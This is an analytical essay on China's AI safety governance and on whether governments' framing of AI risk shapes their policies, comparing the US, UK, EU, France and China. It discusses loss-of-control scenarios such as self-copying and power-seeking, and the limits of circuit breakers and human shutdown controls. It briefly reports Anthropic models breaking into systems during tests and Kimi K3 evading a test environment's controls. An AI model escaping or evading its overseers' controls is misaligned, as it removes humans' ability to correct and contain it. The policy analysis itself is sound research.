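President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, according to the *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) mentions human control in part of one sentence. The ministry wanted developers to make AI more explainable, use more accurate data and "ensure that AI always remains under human control".

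On the reading test, the main source of danger in the initiative is human intent to do harm, and the culprit is often a foreign state. The ministry named terrorists, extremists and organised criminals, and opposed using AI to spread disinformation or interfere in other countries' affairs. It also objected to "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures" that hold back other countries' AI, presumably a reference to American export controls. Its remedies included tests graded by risk, open-source sharing and an AI body within the UN framework.

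In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee resolved to set up a system for supervising AI safety. The resolution included this in a passage on public safety, near food, medicines and biosecurity, but did not specify which dangers the supervisors should look for. Ministries treat Central Committee resolutions as instructions, although they are not laws, and the committee set 2029 as the deadline for its reforms.

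### Twenty-six risks, with loss of control last

That September, TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) to put Xi's initiative into practice. The framework lists 26 risks. Thirteen are *inherent*, meaning they come from models, data or computer systems. The other thirteen come from *applications*, and TC260 divided them into cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks.

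These groups mix different sources of danger. For example, TC260 counted foreign export restrictions as an inherent risk of AI systems because the restrictions can cut off the supply of chips. But governments impose these on purpose, so under the three-source scheme this danger comes from human intent.

The passage on weapons and hacking resembles President Biden's order of October 2023 so closely that the drafters had probably read it. Biden's order also listed a third dangerous ability, evading human control. TC260 included a similar risk but put it last, under ethics, after a risk about changing attitudes to work and having children. This last risk is that AI acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and tries to "seize control from humans".

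A table at the end of the framework matches each risk with technical countermeasures. The only one for loss of control is that AI systems in government, critical infrastructure and other key sectors should have emergency controls. A hospital could use such controls to shut down a faulty diagnostic program, but they would do little about a model that copies itself out of a laboratory, because the laboratory may not be in a key sector and people may not notice the copying in time.

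TC260 addressed the problem indirectly in other passages. It asked developers to use reliable alignment algorithms and test models in sandboxes, and operators in key sectors to be able to switch quickly to human methods after an accident. But it did not ask anyone to test whether a model could copy itself, a test Britain's institute had planned since November 2023.

### What the second version changed

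TC260 and the national computer emergency response centre released Framework 2.0 on 15 September 2025. Both work under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator that wrote the rules for algorithms. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, noted that experts from universities and from companies such as Alibaba and Huawei had contributed. The new version keeps the overall structure of the first, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, but loss of control is much more prominent:

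| | September 2024 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of risks | Inherent risks and application risks | A third group for wider effects on society |
| Place of loss of control | Last risk on the list | A new guiding principle, and first in an appendix on trustworthy AI |
| How it might happen | AI gathers resources, copies itself and seeks power | The same, after a sudden leap in intelligence |
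| Main remedy | Emergency controls in key sectors | Human control at critical stages, with circuit breakers and "one-click control" |
| Open models | Flaws can spread to products built on them | Criminals can also train malicious models more easily |
| Work | Changing attitudes to employment | Much less demand for traditional labour |

An AI circuit breaker would presumably halt a system automatically when it did something forbidden, such as opening an outside connection, while one-click control would let a person stop it. Both are better suited to a runaway model than the first version's emergency controls. However, a circuit breaker works only if its designers anticipated the behaviour, and a person can use one-click control only after noticing a problem. Anthropic, for example, did not notice its models' break-ins until it reviewed its old test runs.

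Framework 2.0 also uses "loss of control" when it warns of losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, because terrorists might get that knowledge from a chatbot. This danger comes from human intent, and the first version already included the remedy of keeping sensitive material out of training data.

The drafters also introduced a way to grade AI risks. According to Sheehan and Singer, the grades in the second version depend on how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, claims that TC260 has a special tier for systems trained with roughly 10²⁶ operations. The first version mentions a threshold but gives no number.

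Hong Yanqing, a law professor in Beijing, wrote that Framework 2.0 had made existential risks a policy consideration. Another expert, writing on the CAC's website, said the new principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Sheehan and Singer pointed out that an AI system outside human control would also be outside the Party's control. Because "controllable" has both a technical and a political meaning, Chinese officials have two reasons to take loss of control seriously.

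### From the framework to standards

Companies face no penalty for ignoring either version of the framework. Sheehan and Singer compared it to NIST's voluntary framework in the United States, but expected China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster. TC260 published a draft map of the necessary standards in January 2025, four months after the first framework. Ten days after releasing the second, it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks.

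The first binding results were about content. Since 1 September 2025, a CAC regulation and a mandatory national standard have required companies to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video. Nobody has a test for whether a model would resist being shut down that is as simple as checking a video for a label.

In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents. Under the guidelines, the Straits Times reported, developers should be able to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" alongside poisoned data and software flaws, which treats it as a fault in a working product that engineers can monitor and repair. This danger is less dramatic than a machine seizing power, but developers were already facing it that summer.

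### The plans for growth

China's main AI plans of the same period focused on subjects other than safety. The government released the Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. One of its 13 points is about safety, and most of the others concern innovation, infrastructure, data, standards and help for poorer countries.

A month later the State Council issued its "AI Plus" policy, which aims to spread AI throughout the economy and society. Its targets are for more than 70% of the relevant users to have adopted smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. Officials must also guard against opaque models, false answers and discriminatory algorithms, but the policy sets no comparable targets for safety, so superiors can measure whether officials fall short on adoption but not on safety.

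CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance from a state research institute, describes the policy as a "flywheel" in which new technology leads to new uses, which lead to more technology. The institute argues that the flywheel needs a "safety core" for growth to last. In this view, as in that of British ministers in 2025, safety is valuable mainly because it supports growth.

The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 continues the same policy. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, summarised the plan's strategy as coordinated innovation in models, chips, cloud computing and applications. The Party's recommendations for the plan also called for better AI laws and ethical rules. Yao's team found that governments in many countries had put development first since 2025, and that safety had lost some prominence.

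Xi tried to combine the two aims at the World AI Conference in July 2026. He compared AI to a legendary horse that can run a thousand *li*, about 500 kilometres, in a day. He said the horse should run fast and steadily, and that AI should be safe, reliable and controllable, the same three adjectives the State Council had used in 2017. Xinhua's commentary on the speech, *从千里马之喻看人工智能发展与治理的辩证之道* (2026), added that without reins the horse might run wild. But the concrete promises Xinhua listed were about access to AI. China would offer 5,000 training places to people from developing countries, build centres for AI applications with regional organisations, and help 30 countries use its weather warning system. A new World AI Cooperation Organization had opened in Shanghai just before the conference.

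### Warnings without a slowdown

In February 2026 a *People's Daily* commentator interviewed Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, about superintelligence. Zeng argued that small differences between a superintelligent system's goals and human values could lead to catastrophe, and that training on human feedback would probably not prevent this. He thought it "better to slow down a bit". China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) published excerpts in English, with a note that the views were not necessarily the newspaper's.

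The Chinese government rejected that advice when it came from Americans. In September, after Anthropic's researchers warned of extinction and the company called for slower development, officials dismissed the warnings as "fearmongering", according to the Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), which argued that Beijing worried less about rogue machines than about people using AI to tear society apart.

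An essay that month by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, supports this view. Chen wrote that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reported that his six main risks included a threat to the political regime. A security minister is likely to focus first on threats from hostile states, as France's defence secretariat does, so the essay is weak evidence of what the CAC or the science ministry feared most.

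### One sentence in Qiushi

The Chinese news site ifeng reported that on 3 November 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for an AI system's whole life cycle. Such standards could cover development and testing, which the 2023 rules for generative AI leave out. But the State Council had listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then dropped it in 2025. In August 2026, a foreign ministry official had spoken only of speeding up research into legislation.

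On 16 November the Party's theory journal *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth") published Qing Yuan's essay on global AI governance, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026). Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan added that during an "intelligence explosion", which usually means AI systems improving themselves faster and faster, AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival.

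This warning takes up one sentence of a long essay. Qing Yuan also describes criminals who had used AI to attack water and power systems in several cities, and military algorithms that could escalate a conflict by mistake. The essay gives more space to inequality between countries, citing World Bank figures that a few rich countries have 87% of large models and 91% of the industry's venture capital. Qing Yuan also blames "certain countries" for export controls and exclusive alliances.

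The proposed remedies fall well short of the warning. Qing Yuan called for laws, monitoring, emergency plans and red lines, but did not say where those lines should be. Qing Yuan also proposed starting international cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as weather warnings, public health and disaster relief. That might build trust, but it postpones work on the most dangerous systems, which Qing Yuan thought were already slipping out of control.

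The LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) collects two readings of the *Qiushi* essay. One is that the essay signals policy. Matt Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Officials and Party members read *Qiushi* to learn what the leadership thinks, and the essay quotes Xi repeatedly. The essay also fits the earlier documents, because Framework 2.0 had described a sudden leap in intelligence a year before.

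On the other reading, the essay gives only the journal's own view. Qing Yuan did not call for slower development or announce a new measure. Xi has said that AI must stay under human control, but he is not reported to have said in the July speech or the November talks that it might end humanity. The Chinese phrase is also ambiguous, since some readers take it to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. Eleven days later the journal's website reprinted the essay's whole first part, including the warning, in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (Qiushi, 2026). This suggests that the editors were comfortable with the warning, but they may not have been drawing attention to it.

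The evidence fits a modest version of the first reading. Experts had already connected Framework 2.0 with human survival, so the idea was familiar to Chinese specialists, but the essay brought it to a much wider official audience. An official who wants to fund research on loss of control can now cite the Party's journal. The essay signals that the subject is acceptable, which is much weaker than a decision to act on it.

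### Two records of the talks with Trump

In May 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States and China would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists, according to the GCSP commentary. In September Xi and Trump agreed to create a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The protocol addresses danger from human intent, while the more general channel could cover danger from any source.

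Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), Xi called on the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua quoted Trump on Taiwan and good relations but reported nothing he said about AI.

The American account was more definite. Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails", and Bessent said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions, jacquesthibs wrote. This sounds broader than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is also vaguer, because a human could be "involved" by approving each strike or by choosing a list of targets a week earlier.

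Trump had opposed global AI regulation at a summit meeting in the same city the day before, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Guardrails between two countries need not involve the UN, so the two positions are compatible, but they leave little room for the UN-centred system China has promoted since 2023. The governments also use different names for the technology. The White House said in September that both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but two months later Xinhua was still writing "artificial intelligence".

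### What a Chinese laboratory has to do

Few of China's binding rules reflect its new language about loss of control:

| Instrument | Force | What it does about loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for generative AI, 2023 | Binding | Nothing specific, and they exempt unreleased models |
| Labelling rules, September 2025 | Binding | Nothing |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law, January 2026 | Binding on the state in general terms | Calls for risk monitoring and safety supervision |
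| Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Guidance | Recommends human control and circuit breakers |
| Guidelines on agents, May 2026 | Guidance, apparently without penalties | Developers should detect and stop improper behaviour |
| AI law | Promised | Unknown |

Suppose a Chinese laboratory finds during an internal test that its unreleased model has copied itself to a rented server. Framework 2.0 recommends a circuit breaker, but the laboratory is free to do without one. If the model had also broken into another company's network, ordinary cybersecurity law would apply, and the network's operator would have to report a serious incident. No binding AI rule seems to require the laboratory to test for self-copying beforehand.

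In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the controls of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. Some Chinese researchers have begun to address such risks themselves. Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework that calls for testing for extreme risks before release, according to the GCSP commentary, but other laboratories do not have to adopt it.

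The CAC could change this without waiting for an AI law by adding tests for deception or self-copying to the security assessment it already requires for public chatbots. That would give the warnings practical effect, at least for products on sale. The assessment would still not cover models used only inside a company, so the promised legislation will matter most if its life-cycle standards bind companies before they release a model.

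## Did the framing shape the policy?

Chinese officials have written about machines escaping human control since 2024, yet China's binding rules still deal mostly with content. President Trump's June 2026 order was about hackers, and it told officials to build a test for hacking. So a government's account of the danger only sometimes predicts what it does, and even then the account may not be the cause.

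### A claim that could turn out false

Loosely stated, the idea that framing shapes policy is almost impossible to refute, because nearly any law fits some sentence in an earlier strategy. A stricter version makes three predictions about a given policy:

1. The government named the source of danger before it chose the instrument.
2. The instrument acts against that source of danger, and would make less sense against a different one.
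3. Governments that framed the danger differently acted differently in similar circumstances.

The comparison between governments is the hardest part to satisfy. It is also the most useful, because the predictions about order and fit would hold whether a minister feared hackers and then paid for better network security, or wanted all along to support the security industry and picked a fear to match.

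The table below infers each framing from what officials and advisers wrote about harm. A budget is often better evidence of what a government believes, but inferring the framing from the budget would be circular here, because the policy instrument would then always match the framing.

| Jurisdiction and period | Main source of danger | Main instrument | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2016 | Institutional failure, some autonomous systems | Research priorities and advice to agencies | Partly |
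| China, 2017 | Falling behind other countries | Industrial targets | Yes |
| France, 2018–2022 | Institutional failure and dependence | Money, mostly for research and defence | No |
| EU, 2018–2021 | Institutional failure | Draft AI Act | Yes |
| US, 2019–2020 | Rival states and slow adoption | Research orders, guidance against needless rules | Yes |
| UK, 2021 | Human intent, and autonomous systems in one passage | Investment screening, promises to monitor AI | Partly |
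| China, 2022–2023 | Institutional failure and human intent, mostly over content | Algorithm registry, duties to control content | Yes |
| UK, 2023–2024 | All three sources, with loss of control prominent | AI Safety Institute | Yes |
| US, 2023–2024 | Human intent and autonomous systems | Duty to report training and safety tests | Partly |
| EU, 2023–2026 | All three, for the most capable models | Safety duties backed by fines | Yes |
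| France, 2024–2026 | Dependence and slow adoption | Investment, approved AI tools for officials | Yes |
| China, 2024–2026 | Human intent, and increasingly loss of control | Content labels, voluntary frameworks | No |
| UK, 2025–2026 | Human intent | More tests and research on loss of control | No |
| US, January 2025 to June 2026 | Rival states and criminals | Repeal of reporting duties, voluntary reviews of hacking ability | Yes |
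| US, September 2026 | All three | Companies' own controls | Partly |

The remedy matches the danger in eight of the 15 rows, but this is weaker evidence of influence than it seems. In several of those eight, including both early Chinese rows, the same text names both the danger and the remedy, so its drafters would have had to contradict themselves for the two not to match.

The cases where policy didn't match the framing are more informative. In France, Villani's team worried about careless use of algorithms, but the government funded laboratories and defence and created no auditors. China's laws have likewise done less about loss of control than its warnings would suggest. The mismatch ran the other way in Britain, where Peter Kyle's letter of February 2025 left out loss of control but his institute expanded its work on the subject.

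In each row marked "partly", officials named autonomous systems as a danger but responded only with research, monitoring, reports or voluntary promises.

### Britain's sentence and the institute two years later

In September 2021 British ministers wrote that they took the risk of non-aligned AGI seriously, and in November 2023 they set up an institute that tests whether models can escape human control. The timing and the institute's work are consistent with the framing having shaped the policy, but the steps in between make the link less clear. The white paper of March 2023 still left AI to existing regulators, and the taskforce that followed it began with other aims besides safety.

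That year GPT-4 came out, the company heads warned about extinction, and Rishi Sunak, who had become prime minister a year after the strategy, took an interest. Sunak would probably still have set up the institute even if officials had left the sentence out in 2021. But the sentence shows that some officials were already thinking about the problem, which may have made it easier to act quickly.

A comparison with France gives the claim more support. Both governments were reacting to the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, but France, whose advisers had called existential threats speculative, responded with a commission on how to compete. However, France also had a promising young company, Mistral, to protect, while Britain's best-known laboratory, DeepMind, already belonged to Google. This difference in industry explains the difference in policy about as well as framing does.

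### A law that changed while legislators were writing it

The order of events in Europe counts against the claim that the framing shaped the policy, because legislators decided to regulate general-purpose models before they agreed on what was dangerous about them. Ministers began to cover these systems because the systems did not fit the draft law's categories, and ChatGPT made the gap urgent. The wording about "issues of control" came last, in a recital.

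The recital's wording mattered more afterwards, because it gave the experts who wrote the Code of Practice more authority to require tests for loss of control. But it influenced the Code only where the law's operative articles allowed. For example, the Code does not always require companies to assess the risk of discrimination, though the recital mentions that too.

### The same companies under two presidents

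The American change of government in January 2025 is the closest thing to an experiment, because the companies, their models, the president's legal powers and the rivalry with China did not change with the inauguration. Biden had treated loss of control over AI as a danger and ordered companies to report their tests. Trump, who worried more about the United States losing its lead in AI, revoked that order on his first day in office.

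This case meets the comparison condition better than any other, but more than the framing changed with the new president. The Republican platform of 2024 had already promised the repeal, and the party's general dislike of regulation could have produced both the framing and the policy.

The following 20 months help to separate them, because the president stayed the same while circumstances changed. Trump asked for voluntary reviews of new models after Anthropic released Mythos, and after the summer's break-ins he signed an accord that also covers models' own behaviour. Events changed the policy, and the framing changed with it. The older framing still influenced the June order, which covers only models that are good at hacking.

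### Chinese rules older than the strategy

China issued its rules for algorithms roughly on the timetable of its 2017 plan, but their content came from earlier controls on news and websites. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*, a 2024 study by researchers from Stanford, Berkeley and elsewhere, supports this reading. The researchers examined eight government policies from the EU, the United States and China, and 16 policies from nine AI developers, and sorted the risks by hand into 314 types within 45 broader categories. One category, "disrupting social order", which includes subverting state authority, appeared only in Chinese regulations and the policies of Chinese companies. The researchers noted that Beijing had such concerns before generative AI became popular.

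In China, a framing did come before the policy, but it was the internet regulator's rather than the State Council's. The regulator already believed that someone must be responsible for whatever the public reads, and it applied that belief to each new technology. Researchers who look only for the influence of national strategies will miss framings like this one, which belong to an agency and can predate its interest in AI.

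The same study hints that developers' policies may follow a framing more closely once it becomes law. Two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Baidu, had policies that covered more than 90% of the risk categories in China's 2023 rules for generative AI. None of the nine developers' policies covered harm to workers, such as intrusive surveillance or worse jobs. Biden had named that harm in his order, but he had asked agencies to act on it and had put little pressure on developers. The comparison is rough because the policies mostly list what users may not do, and a company is unlikely to forbid its customers from reorganising their staff.

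### What larger comparisons add

Researchers who compare many strategies mostly find that governments tell similar stories. Bareis and Katzenbach (2021), in *Talking AI into Being*, closely read 14 documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. In all four countries, leaders presented AI as unstoppable, warned that the nation had to keep up, and concluded that an uncertain future called for their leadership. But they imagined very different societies. German officials wrote about manufacturing and ethics, French ones about human progress, American ones about free enterprise, and Chinese ones about social order.

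Bareis and Katzenbach argued that such visions create a "lock-in", in which a government promises a future and pays for it, the money creates institutes and companies, and politicians then have to keep the promise. This is plausible, but they analysed rhetoric and did not trace whether the money followed the promises. In France, the national audit court found that it often did not.

*Trust in artificial intelligence* (Schmid, Pham and Ferl, 2024) coded 31 American, Chinese and EU documents published between 2015 and 2023. All three governments usually described AI's risks as problems that people could solve, often with more technology, but they differed on how to make AI trustworthy. Chinese officials stressed repairing technical flaws, American officials stressed explaining a system's decisions, and the EU put more weight on human oversight. The EU's emphasis fits its AI Act, but the 2021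 draft of that Act was one of the 31 documents, so the match is not independent evidence that the framing shaped the policy.

Schmid and her co-authors also suggested that strategies give governments *ontological security*, a stable sense of who they are and what they are for. On this view, a strategy that describes a country as a responsible leader in AI can provide that security without changing any policy. That would explain why so many governments publish plans with no budget or deadline.

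The broadest recent comparison, Antoine and Chalmers's *How countries write their AI futures* (2026), covers 56 countries. It used text analysis to score each country's latest strategy on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. It then grouped countries with similar profiles. The United States was grouped with Britain, Brazil and Bangladesh, and China with India, Japan and Estonia. France and Germany were in a group with Saudi Arabia, while Italy, Sweden, Denmark, Austria and Belgium were in the American group.

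This is a problem for the view that strategies predict law. The same AI Act binds France and Italy, whose strategies have different priorities, and it doesn't bind Saudi Arabia. The study is only an indirect test, though, because none of its eight themes covers where the danger comes from. The result also depends on which document is chosen to represent each country. Antoine and Chalmers used Trump's 2025 Action Plan for the United States, and said that his government's legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have put the country elsewhere on the map.

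Research on *securitization* addresses this question more directly. Securitization means presenting an issue as a security threat so that unusual measures seem justified. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded 25 statements by American government bodies, technical organisations and news media. They distinguished the language of threats, which names an enemy and justifies secrecy or emergency action, from the language of risks, which describes possible harm and justifies precautions. The code "adversary" appeared with "militarization" 18 times and with "regulation" once. The code "catastrophic" appeared with "regulation" 19 times and never with "militarization".

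In these texts, then, the kind of remedy varies with the kind of danger named. Trump's order of June 2026, signed a year after the study, fits the pattern well. It names adversaries and criminals and relies on a classified test, and officials kept the resulting framework secret. But Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also found that the language depended on the institution. If defence officials talk about enemies because they work in defence, their job explains both the language and the remedy.

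Azin and Zandhessami (2025), in *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies*, asked more directly whether governments' policy instruments match their goals. They mapped 15 to 20 strategies from a database kept by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and found distinct patterns of alignment and misalignment. Their method can show that a plan is coherent, but the plan may still go unfunded.

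A law can also address fewer dangers than its drafters describe. The AIR researchers counted 23 risk categories in the EU's privacy law and AI Act when they included the recitals, but only seven with mandatory requirements under the AI Act. Their totals are approximate, since they reported seven categories common to all three governments but listed ten.

### Powers, industry, events and lobbying

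If framing does not explain most of the record, existing legal powers may explain some of it. They explain the form of a policy well. Biden relied on an old defence production law, the EU on its product safety rules, and China's internet regulator on its existing control of content. But Trump inherited Biden's powers and used them differently, and Britain created an institute that had no legal powers.

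Industrial position explains some of the resistance to rules. France argued for light duties on model developers once it had one of its own, Mistral, and the EU's strictest safety duties fall mostly on American companies. AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalism(s)* (2024) treats national AI policy largely as industrial policy. The fear of dependence also follows industrial position. According to Chatham House, a London research institute, mid-sized powers increasingly distrust foreign cloud providers, especially American ones, and so want computing capacity at home. But France had no Mistral in 2018, and it still did not create the auditors Villani proposed. Industrial position also cannot explain why American policy changed suddenly in 2025.

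Events are the best guide to when governments acted, but a worse guide to what they did. Within nine months of ChatGPT's release, Britain had set up its taskforce, the European Parliament had voted on foundation models and China had issued rules for generative AI. The break-ins of summer 2026 led the European Commission to formally demand information under a law that carries fines, while they led Trump to sign a voluntary accord. The Commission had gained its powers that August, whereas Trump had revoked the nearest American equivalent.

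Lobbying mainly affects how strict a policy is. After companies complained, the White House shortened its review period and the EU delayed its rules for high-risk systems. But the Commission refused to delay the duties for general-purpose models.

Framing most clearly affects which harms a policy tests for. Europe's Code requires tests for loss of control, while the American order of June 2026 provides for tests of hacking ability. Two governments can spend the same amount evaluating the same model, and only the one that tests for loss of control may find out that the model resists being switched off.

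### Whom does the language of danger serve?

Many critics think that talk about AI's dangers mainly helps the people who build the technology or govern with it. *WHO and artificial intelligence*, a 2025 study of health policy, summarises one version of this complaint, that stories about superintelligence distract from present harm and hide other political motives. Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, argued that Beijing presents AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public.

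Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, applied the same criticism to the critics. They compared a text by a group that warns of extinction, one by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants faster development, and one by researchers concerned with present injustice. They argued that each camp narrows the choices governments consider, because those who fear extinction want central control, those who want speed reject regulation, and some of those who study injustice see reform as futile. With only one text per camp, the comparison is better evidence of what the camps believe than of what any government did as a result.

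Other researchers think the language matters because it directs law and spending. *The global AI race*, from the Berlin research institute HIIG, calls these framings "more than mere talk". According to *Reflections on the human role in AI policy formulations*, a strategy binds nobody, but research groups must fit its priorities to win grants, and when public bodies buy software, they create a market for the qualities they ask for.

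These positions are compatible, because in Zeng's account the language serves the Chinese government by getting others to act. Who bears the burden is still disputed. If warnings about loss of control mainly served AI companies, policies based on them should burden those companies little. The White House accord fits that description, since the signatories organise their own audits and risk few penalties. The EU used similar language about control, but its rules fit the description badly, because some companies resisted them and any company that breaks them can face a large fine.

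### What the documents leave out

A published strategy contains what its drafters could agree to print, and it rarely shows who asked for a passage or had one removed. The public knows about the EU expert group's abandoned red lines because someone leaked a draft and members talked to journalists. Matt Sheehan had to ask advisers to find out why China's rules for algorithms protect workers. The American framework for reviewing new models is not public.

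Governments also copy one another's wording, as the EU did from the Bletchley Declaration and China probably did from Biden's order, so shared wording is poor evidence that they reached the same conclusion independently. Copying also weakens comparisons between governments, which are already limited because they cover only five jurisdictions.

Internal papers would be better evidence, especially successive drafts, budget requests and meeting minutes. In Britain they could show whether anyone mentioned the 2021 sentence about AGI when proposing the taskforce in the spring of 2023. The British government normally releases such papers after about 20 years, so historians may not see them until 2043.
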